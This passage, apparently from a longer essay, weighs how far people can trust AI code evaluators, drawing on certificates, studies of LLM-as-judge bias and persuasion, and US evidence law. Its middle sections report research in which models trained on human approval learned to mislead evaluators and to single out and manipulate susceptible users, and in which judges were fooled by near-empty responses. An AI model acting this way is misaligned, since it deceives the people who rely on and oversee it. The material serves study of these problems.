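Magnus leaves open that people can sometimes trust a chatbot, but he asks them to have a reason they can explain clearly, and he argues that the familiar methods don't provide one. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and a current chatbot that can search the web might well find the right papers. He goes too far in claiming that chatbots have no model of anything except discourse. He discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it represented the state of the board. He replies that in an ordinary chatbot, everything else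 it had learned, including Shakespeare's *Othello*, would influence such a representation. But this shows only that context can mislead a chatbot, which could still have a representation of the game. Developers can measure how often context misleads it.

Magnus's argument applies much less to a narrow evaluator. He thinks a single accuracy figure makes no sense for chatbots, because accuracy depends on the product, its version, the topic and the wording of the prompt. A company can fix all of these for a code evaluator by using one version with one prompt and testing it only on Python patches. It can also start a new session for each patch so that earlier questions don't affect the answer. The reviewer can then cite the test results as her reason for trusting the evaluator. If she chats with it instead, most of Magnus's objections apply again.

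### Reasons the reviewer can check

The lawyer in Magnus's example would have been better off with a link to each case than with an assurance that the cases were real. An evaluator can likewise provide something to check along with its verdict. Suppose it rejects a patch and adds that the login page crashes when the username is empty. If the reviewer tries this and the page crashes, her belief that the patch is broken now rests on the crash rather than on the evaluator's word or error rate, and an anonymous note reporting the same crash would have been just as useful.

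This third option avoids several problems with the other two. It doesn't matter whether the evaluator has beliefs, intends to inform her or can answer for its verdict. It also doesn't matter that a model's stated reason often differs from what drove its choice, as Freedman and Toni found, because the page crashes regardless of why the evaluator mentioned it.

Rejections are easier to check than approvals. One input that crashes the page shows that a patch is broken, but however many inputs work, another might still fail. To show that a patch is correct, the evaluator would need to supply a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification. A small program called a proof checker can verify that proof. Computer scientists have applied this idea since the 1990s in proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it complies with a stated safety policy. The recipient can run the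 checker without trusting whoever wrote the code or the proof.

A proof also gives better protection against work optimised to impress the evaluator, because an AI can't get a false proof past a correct checker. The reviewer still relies on an instrument, the checker, but it is much simpler than a language model and other people can inspect it. She also relies on whoever wrote the specification, since a patch that leaks passwords can have a valid proof if the specification doesn't mention them.

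Reasons in prose are less dependable. If the evaluator returns three paragraphs on why the patch is safe, the reviewer can check them only by doing much of the work she wanted to avoid. She may be persuaded without checking. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites research in which people judging witnesses relied on how confident the witnesses seemed, even when their accounts contained contradictions and fallacies. This seems to get worse in groups, so a team of reviewers may be no safer than one. If nobody checks the explanation, the reviewer is still relying on the evaluator's word or its record.

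### Jülich's certificates

Michael Jülich's *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* proposes making checkable grounds, or certificates, compulsory in high-stakes domains, which are those where outputs can affect interests such as health, liberty, legal status or public debate. A patch to a hospital's software might qualify, unlike one to a hobby project.

Jülich argues that the grounds for a machine's verdict must be open to challenge when the verdict appears, which is more than people usually ask of each other. His reason is that journalists and experts typically speak under their own names and answer for their mistakes afterwards, through corrections, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, while a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly answerable for it.

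His main example is an invented scandal. A cabinet secretary has leased public oil reserves on generous terms, there are rumours of gifts from the company, and a citizen asks a chatbot whether the secretary is corrupt. The chatbot applies a published standard for "serious corruption", which requires that the secretary held office, awarded the leases on favourable terms, and received a benefit worth at least $500,000 in exchange. At first, the records establish only that he held office and awarded the leases. They put the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000, so it may or may not reach the threshold. The chatbot therefore has to return "Undetermined" and list what is missing.

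Later, a congressional committee finds that the payments were made in exchange for favourable terms, and new records narrow the estimate of their value to between $760,000 and $840,000. The evidence now supports every part of the standard, so the chatbot may assert that the secretary's conduct meets it. The citizen can accept the evidence and still ask who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. If the chatbot had instead returned "87% likely to be corrupt", he would have nothing as specific to challenge.

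Denying a claim takes more than a lack of evidence for it. To deny that the secretary was corrupt, the chatbot would need grounds that rule out every way he could have met the standard. For code, approval is harder to justify than rejection, and an evaluator following Jülich's rule would need something like a proof to approve a patch. The proof would also have to be about the exact version under review. Jülich makes the same point with a genuine committee report that turns out to be about a different lease.

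Jülich shows that a system can't promise a certified yes or no in every case unless some procedure can settle every case. Where no such procedure exists, the system has to abstain in some cases, issue some verdicts without certificates, or treat a lack of proof as a no, unless its designers exclude the difficult cases. He recommends letting it abstain. The problem arises for software too, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop running.

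Jülich acknowledges that under his requirement, producing and checking certificates takes time and money, and users get fewer verdicts. The system also has to identify exactly which claim it is making, which is difficult in free-flowing prose, so he suggests that early versions use fixed templates. People may still not look at the certificate. He cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources didn't make participants significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. Auditors could check the certificates instead, but then most users would be taking the auditors' word.

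Abstaining can also do harm. If the chatbot keeps returning "Undetermined" about the secretary, people may take it as a hint that he is guilty. Groups whose official records are poorly kept may get this result more often, and wait longer for benefits or face more scrutiny because of it. A company can lower its abstention rate by finding better evidence or by declaring the difficult cases out of scope, so a low rate isn't necessarily a good sign.

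A certificate also can't show that the standard is good. Jülich leaves thresholds such as the $500,000 to legal and democratic institutions, and admits that a finding from a corrupt committee could still qualify as evidence. The certificate would show that the chatbot had relied on the committee, so people could challenge the finding, but it wouldn't reveal the corruption.

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how much we need grounds for the particular claim, which an error rate doesn't provide. Jülich thinks that public verdicts need such grounds, and this is convincing when the claim accuses someone. If the chatbot has wrongly called a secretary corrupt, it is no answer to the secretary that it was right about 99 other officials. For most patches, the reviewer has no similar reason to insist on a proof. If the work hasn't been optimised to pass and 0.6% of approved patches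 are defective, she can merge them and undo the occasional mistake. For the hospital's software, she might reasonably want the proof. But if the evaluator returns "Undetermined" on the afternoon of a release, she still has to decide whether to delay it, ask a colleague or ship the old version. Jülich holds that institutions must decide separately what to do in such cases.

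## How AI evaluators and the people who rely on them perform

The error rates in the reviewer's worked example were invented. Researchers measure real ones by having a language model judge answers, usually by picking the better of two or marking one right or wrong, and comparing its verdicts with those of experts or an answer key. If the judge works like a calibrated device, its errors should stay much the same across a known range of cases, regardless of irrelevant details, whereas an interested witness's errors should tend to favour someone, such as the judge itself or the person reading the verdict.

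### Agreement with experts

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) helped make language models popular as judges with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that when choosing the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

Agreement can be much lower on specialist questions. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (2025), Szymanski and colleagues asked specialists in dietetics and mental health to compare pairs of model answers in their own fields. The specialists agreed with the language model judge's overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

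Krumdick and colleagues (2025) found one reason for such gaps in *No Free Labels*, whose test questions included some on business and finance. AI judges agreed with human experts much less on questions the judges couldn't answer correctly themselves. Giving a judge a correct reference answer raised agreement considerably. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more often when given good reference answers than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given answers written by a model.

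These results fit both views of the evaluator, since a witness's competence and an instrument's range are both limited. The finding about reference answers fits the reading view a little better, since a device that compares a sample with a standard can only be as good as the standard. Newer models probably score higher than those in these studies, but the reviewer can't assume that a judge's agreement rate on chatbot conversations also holds for her patches.

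### Order and wording

A judge that compares two answers should prefer the same one whichever comes first. Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Judging the Judges*, with 15 language models as judges, 22 kinds of task and more than 150,000 comparisons. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed. Chance could not explain the capable judges' preference for a position, but the strength of that preference varied a lot between judges and tasks. The preference depended heavily on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on their length.

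An AI judge's tendency to favour whatever comes first fits the reading view well. A developer can run each comparison in both orders and discard the verdicts that flip, much as a shopkeeper whose balance has slightly unequal arms can weigh a bag in each pan and combine the results. The interested-witness view doesn't explain the tendency, because nobody gains from it.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues studied judges that compare a response with a known correct answer. The judges often accepted responses that contained no answer, only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". If a colleague approved such responses, we would conclude that he hadn't read them. As an instrument, the judge was partly measuring whether the text looked like the start of a solution. The researchers reduced the problem by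 training a judge on empty responses marked as wrong. But they could do this only because they had found the fault, and a model trained to win the judge's approval might find others first.

### Preference for a model's own output

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found a bias that looks much more like an interested witness's. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

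A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) separated the two explanations by using problems with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Much of the preference was deserved, since models that were better at solving the problems were also better judges. But models still tended to prefer their own answer to a correct one when their own was wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they favoured their own answer more strongly. Having a model write out its reasoning before giving a verdict reduced this preference for its own wrong answers.

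A judge can favour its own outputs without caring about its own success. Someone who thinks that "accommodate" has one *m* will overlook the mistake as easily in a stranger's letters as in her own. If a judge's bias works this way, the judge should also favour other models that make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) controlled for the models' accuracy and still found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

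So the bias has the effect that the witness view predicts, but much of its cause may be a blind spot that an instrument can also have. This matters to a company that uses one model to write patches and another to evaluate them. The company might treat self-preference as a conflict of interest and buy the evaluator from a different supplier. That would help if the bias depended on the evaluator recognising its own work, but much less if the two suppliers' models miss the same bugs.

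### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

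This fits both views, because two instruments or two witnesses may not be independent. The trend weakens the case for the reviewer's plan to add a second evaluator. As evaluators improve, each one makes fewer errors, but a second one may catch a smaller share of those that remain. The overlap could be larger or smaller on code, because patches are quite different from test questions with fixed options.

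### Training on human approval

When developers can't check whether a model's output is right, they often reward it for output that people prefer, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the output. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, using answers the model produced before and after RLHF. Some answers were about long reading passages, and others were computer programs.

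After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried. The programs were also harder to read. Probes of the models' internal activity did not reliably detect the problem, though they had worked on models deliberately trained to mislead.

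Later work found that the effect can depend on who is giving the approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Using other language models as judges to filter out bad examples during training helped in some settings but backfired in others by making the manipulation subtler. OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with a public product. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

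These results fit the witness view better than any others in this section, because a model that behaves differently with different people can pass a test and still mislead the person who relies on it. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the model intended to mislead. If developers rewarded the evaluator for verdicts that reviewers liked, a reviewer's satisfaction with it is poor evidence that it works.

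### Whether people check

A reviewer could protect herself by checking the evaluator's grounds, and chatbots increasingly cite sources to make this possible. Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), tested whether citations lead people to verify what they read. Their experiment, the one on political searches that Jülich cites, had a conjoint design, in which researchers vary several features at once to separate the effect of each. The 1,417 participants, all in Germany, considered AI answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections. The answers differed in topic, accuracy, cited sources, and whether they carried a notice about verifying the information.

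In an experiment by Knor and colleagues, neither the notices nor the cited sources significantly increased verification, and highly credible sources reduced it, regardless of how much people trusted those sources. The content of the answer had more influence, and people were more likely to verify an answer they already doubted. The experiment measured what people chose to do, and people may be even less careful when they are busy.

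This fits the witness view of how people respond. Participants seem to have treated a citation as a credential and felt reassured without checking it. It can be reasonable to trust a citation to a respected newspaper without opening the article, but a model can cite a real article that doesn't support its claim, and the reader will find out only by opening it.

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used. Checking this way can reveal that Copilot misread a source, but not that the source itself is wrong.

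*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people who used an AI system to help them judge whether claims were true, also linked doubt to checking. People who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice (a correlation of 0.43) and somewhat less likely to use the evidence behind it (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations don't establish that trust caused either behavior, and trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Checking when in doubt works well if doubt tends to arise when the system is wrong. If an evaluator's wrong verdicts look just like its correct ones, a reviewer who checks only when in doubt will miss the most convincing errors.

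People don't automatically trust AI output. Participants in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment on a sample representative of the US population, trusted AI search results less on average than traditional ones. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gave 22 people an automatic fact-checker and manual tools for checking articles based on data. For 12 of them, trust grew when the two methods agreed and fell when the results were inconsistent. This is close to calibration, like checking a new thermometer against an old one, so it fits the reading view. Thirteen preferred to let the AI start and to make the decision themselves. But those who worked with AI or data tended to use the automatic checker as little as possible, while people with less experience of data were more willing to rely on it. If that pattern is general, the people who rely most on an evaluator are often the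 least able to notice its mistakes.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

An AI evaluator that explains its verdict also argues for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems persuade people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The models in the attitude experiments included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

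The researchers tried to give the AI strong human competition. They held a tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited back the best tenth or so. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a neutral chat about something else did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Even after the researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, the AI moved ratings 4.1 points further than they did.

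The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. It normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limit, the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. There were only 13 groups, and the limit changed length, speed and content together, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves made the groups persuasive. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

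People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and their answers barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People's sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

People check a witness by asking whether the speaker lied, and here that check failed. The result fits the witness view as a description of how people listened, but it also gives the reviewer a strong reason not to rely on listening that way. If an evaluator returns three paragraphs with fifteen specific claims about her patch, they may persuade her more than one claim would, even if most are wrong. She would do better to pick two of the claims and test them. The comparison is limited because the researchers had instructed these systems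 to persuade, and a developer can ask an evaluator for only a verdict. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* cites an earlier study by Hackenburg in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so developers who reward convincing explanations may get less accurate ones.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. When the researchers contacted participants from the attitude experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable lasting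 effect on donations. This fading is reassuring about politics but not about code review, because the reviewer merges a patch the same afternoon, before the influence has faded.

### A laboratory that measures itself

AI companies now use their own models to produce figures about themselves that the public relies on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August,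 up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work.

Claude was therefore judging how much Claude had done, for a company with an interest in the answer. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method. The studies of self-preference suggest that the ratings could be too generous. The ratings could also be too high if AI agents document their work more thoroughly than people do, because the records would make the agents' share look bigger.

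If AI outputs are instrument readings, a steady bias would distort the trend less than the level. Bathroom scales that always show two kilograms too much still show correctly that someone has gained five. So the growth since February is probably real if the same model rated both months from the same kinds of record, but the figure of 26% needs separate validation. To validate it, people would have to independently rate a sample of the same work and report how often, and in which direction, they disagreed with Claude. When Anthropic published the index, it was still planning to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have access to internal data and monitor figures like this one.

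The same figures cover the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. In August, one monitor examined more than a billion of the agents' decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. As Mint reports, a second system reviews work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which some 50 reach a person. These numbers measure how often the monitors blocked or flagged something, but not how many harmful actions they missed. To estimate that, someone would have to plant known harmful actions among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitors missed.

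*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the reason was help from AI. That is consistent with a large rise in Claude's share of the work, but it can't confirm that the share is 26%. METR also warned that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. If so, part of the evidence for faster progress depends on judges like the ones in this section.

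Readers receive METR's report as testimony. The group takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so readers know which organisation is accountable for them, but must take its word for much of the supporting evidence.

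## How courts treat machine statements as evidence

A jury has to decide a case on the evidence the judge admits and can't wait for more. In the United States, the rules a judge applies to a machine's output depend partly on whether the output counts as a statement or a measurement.

Suppose the reviewer merges the patch into a hospital's software, the software fails, and the hospital sues her company. At trial, she tells the jury that the evaluator returned "correct and safe to merge". The hospital's lawyers would have an obvious objection if she were repeating what a colleague had told her, but it is much less clear that they can object to the evaluator's output.

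### Hearsay and confrontation

They would object that the colleague's words are hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that a party uses to prove that what it states is true. Judges usually exclude hearsay because the jury can't watch the speaker answer questions under oath. Roth's 2017 article *Machine Testimony* lists the usual worries about such speakers, who may be insincere or ambiguous, or may have misremembered or misperceived what happened. So if the company wants to prove that the patch was sound, it normally has to bring the colleague to court. If it only wants to prove that the reviewer took care before merging, his words aren't hearsay, because it matters only that she heard them, not whether he was right. The rule has many exceptions, such as the one for routine business records.

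In criminal trials, the Constitution's Confrontation Clause also gives defendants a right "to be confronted with the witnesses against" them. Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, explains that since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) this right has covered only "testimonial" statements, which seem to include those that people make or understand as evidence for a trial. This legal sense is narrower than the philosophers' sense of testimony, which also covers a stranger telling a traveller the way to her hotel.

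The Supreme Court has applied the defendant's right to confront witnesses to forensic reports that people write. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), it held that prosecutors couldn't use a chemist's sworn certificate that a substance was cocaine unless the chemist testified. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), it held that an expert can't simply pass on another analyst's testimonial statements to the jury (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). But Coleman points out that the Court has also implied it might treat a device's printout differently. If it did, a police laboratory could avoid the requirement by replacing its analysts with machines. He argues that courts should count the machines' statements as testimonial when they replace an analyst's.

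### Why a machine is not a declarant

Courts generally hold that a machine can't be a declarant, the person who makes a statement. Roth illustrates their reasoning with *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer testified that she had taken the coordinates from a GPS device and entered them into Google Earth, which placed a labelled "tack" on the map north of the border. Lizarraga-Tirado objected that the tack was hearsay.

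The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the tack was an assertion and that it would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had put it there. But because a mechanical process had produced it, the court treated it like physical evidence. Prosecutors only had to authenticate it, which means showing that it was what they claimed, or persuade the judge to accept its accuracy without proof.

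This result follows from the hearsay rule's definition of an assertion, which requires a declarant who intends to assert something, a requirement much like Grice's. The rule also gives an answer to Freiman and Miller's question about the airport loudspeaker, though not a satisfying one. A tack on a map can have the same effect on a jury whether an officer or Google Earth places it, but a different rule applies in each case. Courts haven't been entirely consistent either. Roth cites a 2008 Delaware case in which the court excluded MapQuest's driving estimates as hearsay.

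Furman, a judge who chairs the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, gives another reason why the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI. The solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This reason is weak, because judges treat a dead person's statements as hearsay even though nobody can cross-examine the dead. A lawyer could also question a chatbot on a screen in the courtroom, but the answers might not be much use, since Freedman and Toni found that models' stated reasons often differ from what drove their choices.

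### What each legal category misses

Roth argues that courts force machine output into one of three existing categories: hearsay, physical evidence, or the method behind an expert's opinion. Each category leaves some sources of error unexamined.

Judges who treat the output as hearsay look for a human declarant, such as the programmer or the operator. Roth grants that these people may be partly responsible for the output but denies that they are its only source. She uses "distributed cognition" to describe how people and devices produce a conclusion together. An operator could testify sincerely without knowing that the software is wrong.

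Judges who treat the output as physical evidence mainly ask whether it is authentic. The evaluator's log could be authentic even if the evaluator approves every patch. Federal rules let a party authenticate output by showing that a process produces an accurate result, but Furman's committee notes that this requires much less proof than the standard for expert evidence does.

That standard applies when an expert relies on the machine, because judges must then check that the expert's methods are reliable. But Roth warns that experts often just repeat what the machine produced, which creates "a veneer of scrutiny". An expert might explain in general how a program interprets DNA without anyone examining the settings the laboratory used in the case.

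Roth would instead ask whether the jury has to rely on the machine as a source, and what could make that source wrong. A smart speaker's recording only reproduces what people said near it. A fitness tracker measures the wearer's body and reports its own calculations, so its credibility matters, and she says the same of clocks and DNA software. This is a wider sense of "testimony" than most philosophers use, since a clock doesn't assert anything.

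She calls the ways such sources go wrong "black box dangers". A machine may produce falsehoods by design, because of how people coded it or what it learned from data. Its output may be vague or ambiguous, or it may analyse an event wrongly. Bad programming, wrong inputs and worn parts can all contribute. Rival expert systems have reached different conclusions about the same scientific evidence.

Roth proposes several safeguards:

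- Developers and operators should follow protocols for design, input and operation. These could include software testing and "adversarial design", which builds competing points of view into a program's assumptions.
- Before the trial, the other side should be able to try different inputs, and to see the machine's earlier outputs and, if necessary, its source code.
- Judges should require authentication and, for machines that do an expert's job, proof of reliability.
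- At the trial, lawyers should be able to impeach the machine, which means attacking its credibility, and call the people behind it where the jury needs to hear from them.
- Judges should instruct juries about machine evidence, and lawmakers could require other evidence to corroborate it.

She also thinks a machine can be a "witness" under the Confrontation Clause. The defendant would then have a right to impeach it meaningfully, which might not require anyone to face him in court. If the hospital's lawyers could run the evaluator on fifty broken versions of the patch, they would probably learn more than by questioning the reviewer for an afternoon.

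### Persons and processes

Cheng and Nunn (2019), in *Beyond the Witness*, would reorganise evidence law around this sort of testing. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth's reply, summarises their argument that trials now depend heavily on standardised processes, such as chemical tests and machine-generated records, whose faults cross-examination does little to expose. They would therefore keep the traditional courtroom safeguards for evidence that comes from a person. When evidence comes from a process, the other side would get more information before the trial, including error rates, and could scrutinise the process directly. They think the Supreme Court was wrong to require the chemist to testify in *Melendez-Diaz*, because the evidence came from a process.

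Their approach avoids the question of whether a machine intends anything. But Roth replies that most evidence comes from a mixture of people and processes. The chemist's certificate depended on a machine, but it also gave a person's assurance that someone had cleaned, calibrated and maintained the machine. She agrees that cross-examination might reveal little, since the chemist wouldn't remember the test months later. Maintenance and contamination logs could reveal more. Human testimony also involves processes. When an eyewitness picks a suspect from a set of photographs, how the police arranged and showed them can affect the choice, so the jury needs to know how they did it.

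Roth would therefore measure people's error rates too, when that would help the jury. She also points out that error rates don't cover everything a machine reports. DNA software produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the defendant contributed to the sample than if he didn't. Tests on known samples measure how often the software links the wrong person to a sample, but they can't easily show whether a ratio of ten trillion should have been one trillion. The defence therefore also needs to see the assumptions behind the ratio.

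This reply is convincing, and it also applies to the patch. The evaluator's verdict depends on a model, but also on the prompt somebody wrote and the version of the patch somebody uploaded. If a judge classified the verdict as the product of a process and stopped there, perhaps nobody would ask the reviewer how many times she resubmitted the patch before it passed.

Roth (2023), in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, traces the emphasis on cross-examination to the mid-nineteenth century, when lawyers developed it into an art and courts became more concerned about insincerity. Cross-examination is especially good at exposing insincerity, but much less useful against an honest eyewitness who is mistaken. On this account, machines have drawn attention to a weakness that evidence law already had.

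### Confronting a machine or a person

Scholars who think the Confrontation Clause covers some machine statements disagree about how a defendant could confront a machine. Coleman cites a 2024 article by Benjamin Welton that discusses live testimony, disclosing the source code, giving the defence more information before the trial, and letting the defence tinker with the machine. Source code could expose a faulty formula in a breath tester. It would reveal much less about a language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training, so the defence would usually do better to run its own test cases on the model.

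Coleman argues that prosecutors who want to use a testimonial machine statement must produce a live human witness whom the defence can cross-examine, and that access to the machine is never enough. He thinks this helps with reliability, but his main reason is dignity. In his view, a defendant has an interest in having a human accuser face and acknowledge him, which even an error-free system couldn't do. The witness would be someone closely connected with the system, and courts would consider that person's involvement, knowledge, responsibility and ability to represent it. If a fully automated laboratory matched a defendant's DNA, for instance, a court might refuse to admit the report unless a person had reviewed it.

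The dignity argument fits well with assurance theories, according to which a speaker who takes responsibility for a claim gives the hearer something that evidence alone doesn't. It helps much less with accuracy, because a witness could treat the defendant with respect and still be unable to explain why the result was wrong. Coleman mentions a "human-plus" approach that requires prosecutors to produce both the person and the machine, which would be safer. His argument has little bearing on the hospital's lawsuit, because the Confrontation Clause protects only criminal defendants.

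### Proposed Rule 707

The federal rule-makers took expert testimony as their model. Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to meet standards of reliability. It doesn't clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, perhaps through a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and doesn't know how it works. Furman's committee drafted Rule 707 to fill this gap. The original version covered "machine-generated" evidence. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that it exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and in May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead.

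The revised rule would apply if a party offered AI output without an expert and the same claim would have been expert testimony coming from a person. The party would then have to show that the output:

1. will help the judge or jury
2. is based on sufficient facts or data
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods
4. reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case

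A software engineer's opinion that the patch was correct would almost certainly be expert testimony, so the evaluator's verdict would have to meet these requirements whether or not the evaluator had asserted anything. The company would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the evaluator works, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The company would also have to notify the hospital before the trial.

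The committee's draft note tells judges to consider whether the training data suit the case, whether the system has been validated in similar circumstances, whether someone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether others can reproduce the output. People ask much the same questions when they calibrate an instrument. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the output hasn't shown it to be reliable. An expert can overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and showing that its error rate is low, which is important for language models.

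The draft also uses an idea from the hearsay rules. Furman's committee worries that the opposing party can't cross-examine an AI system at trial. It suggests that lawyers might attack the system's output by pointing to earlier inconsistent outputs, as they may with a person whose hearsay a court has admitted. The committee also advises judges to consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

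The rule may never take effect. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the original draft, and Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes a later letter in which the department argued that existing rules were enough. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft until it had heard from technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panelists at the committee's 15 October session in Boston struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's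 *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" their AI project.

The revised draft defines AI so broadly that the definition arguably covers a thermostat. It includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The requirement that the output resemble expert testimony rules out most such cases. Roth suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360, which would emphasize the kind of claim and avoid having to define AI.

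### Extending the hearsay rule

*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents a different solution, proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. No current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty, although the same statement from a neighbour would be hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements, so that judges would exclude them unless an exception applied. Courts would then treat AI systems like speakers without requiring anyone to show that the systems have intentions.

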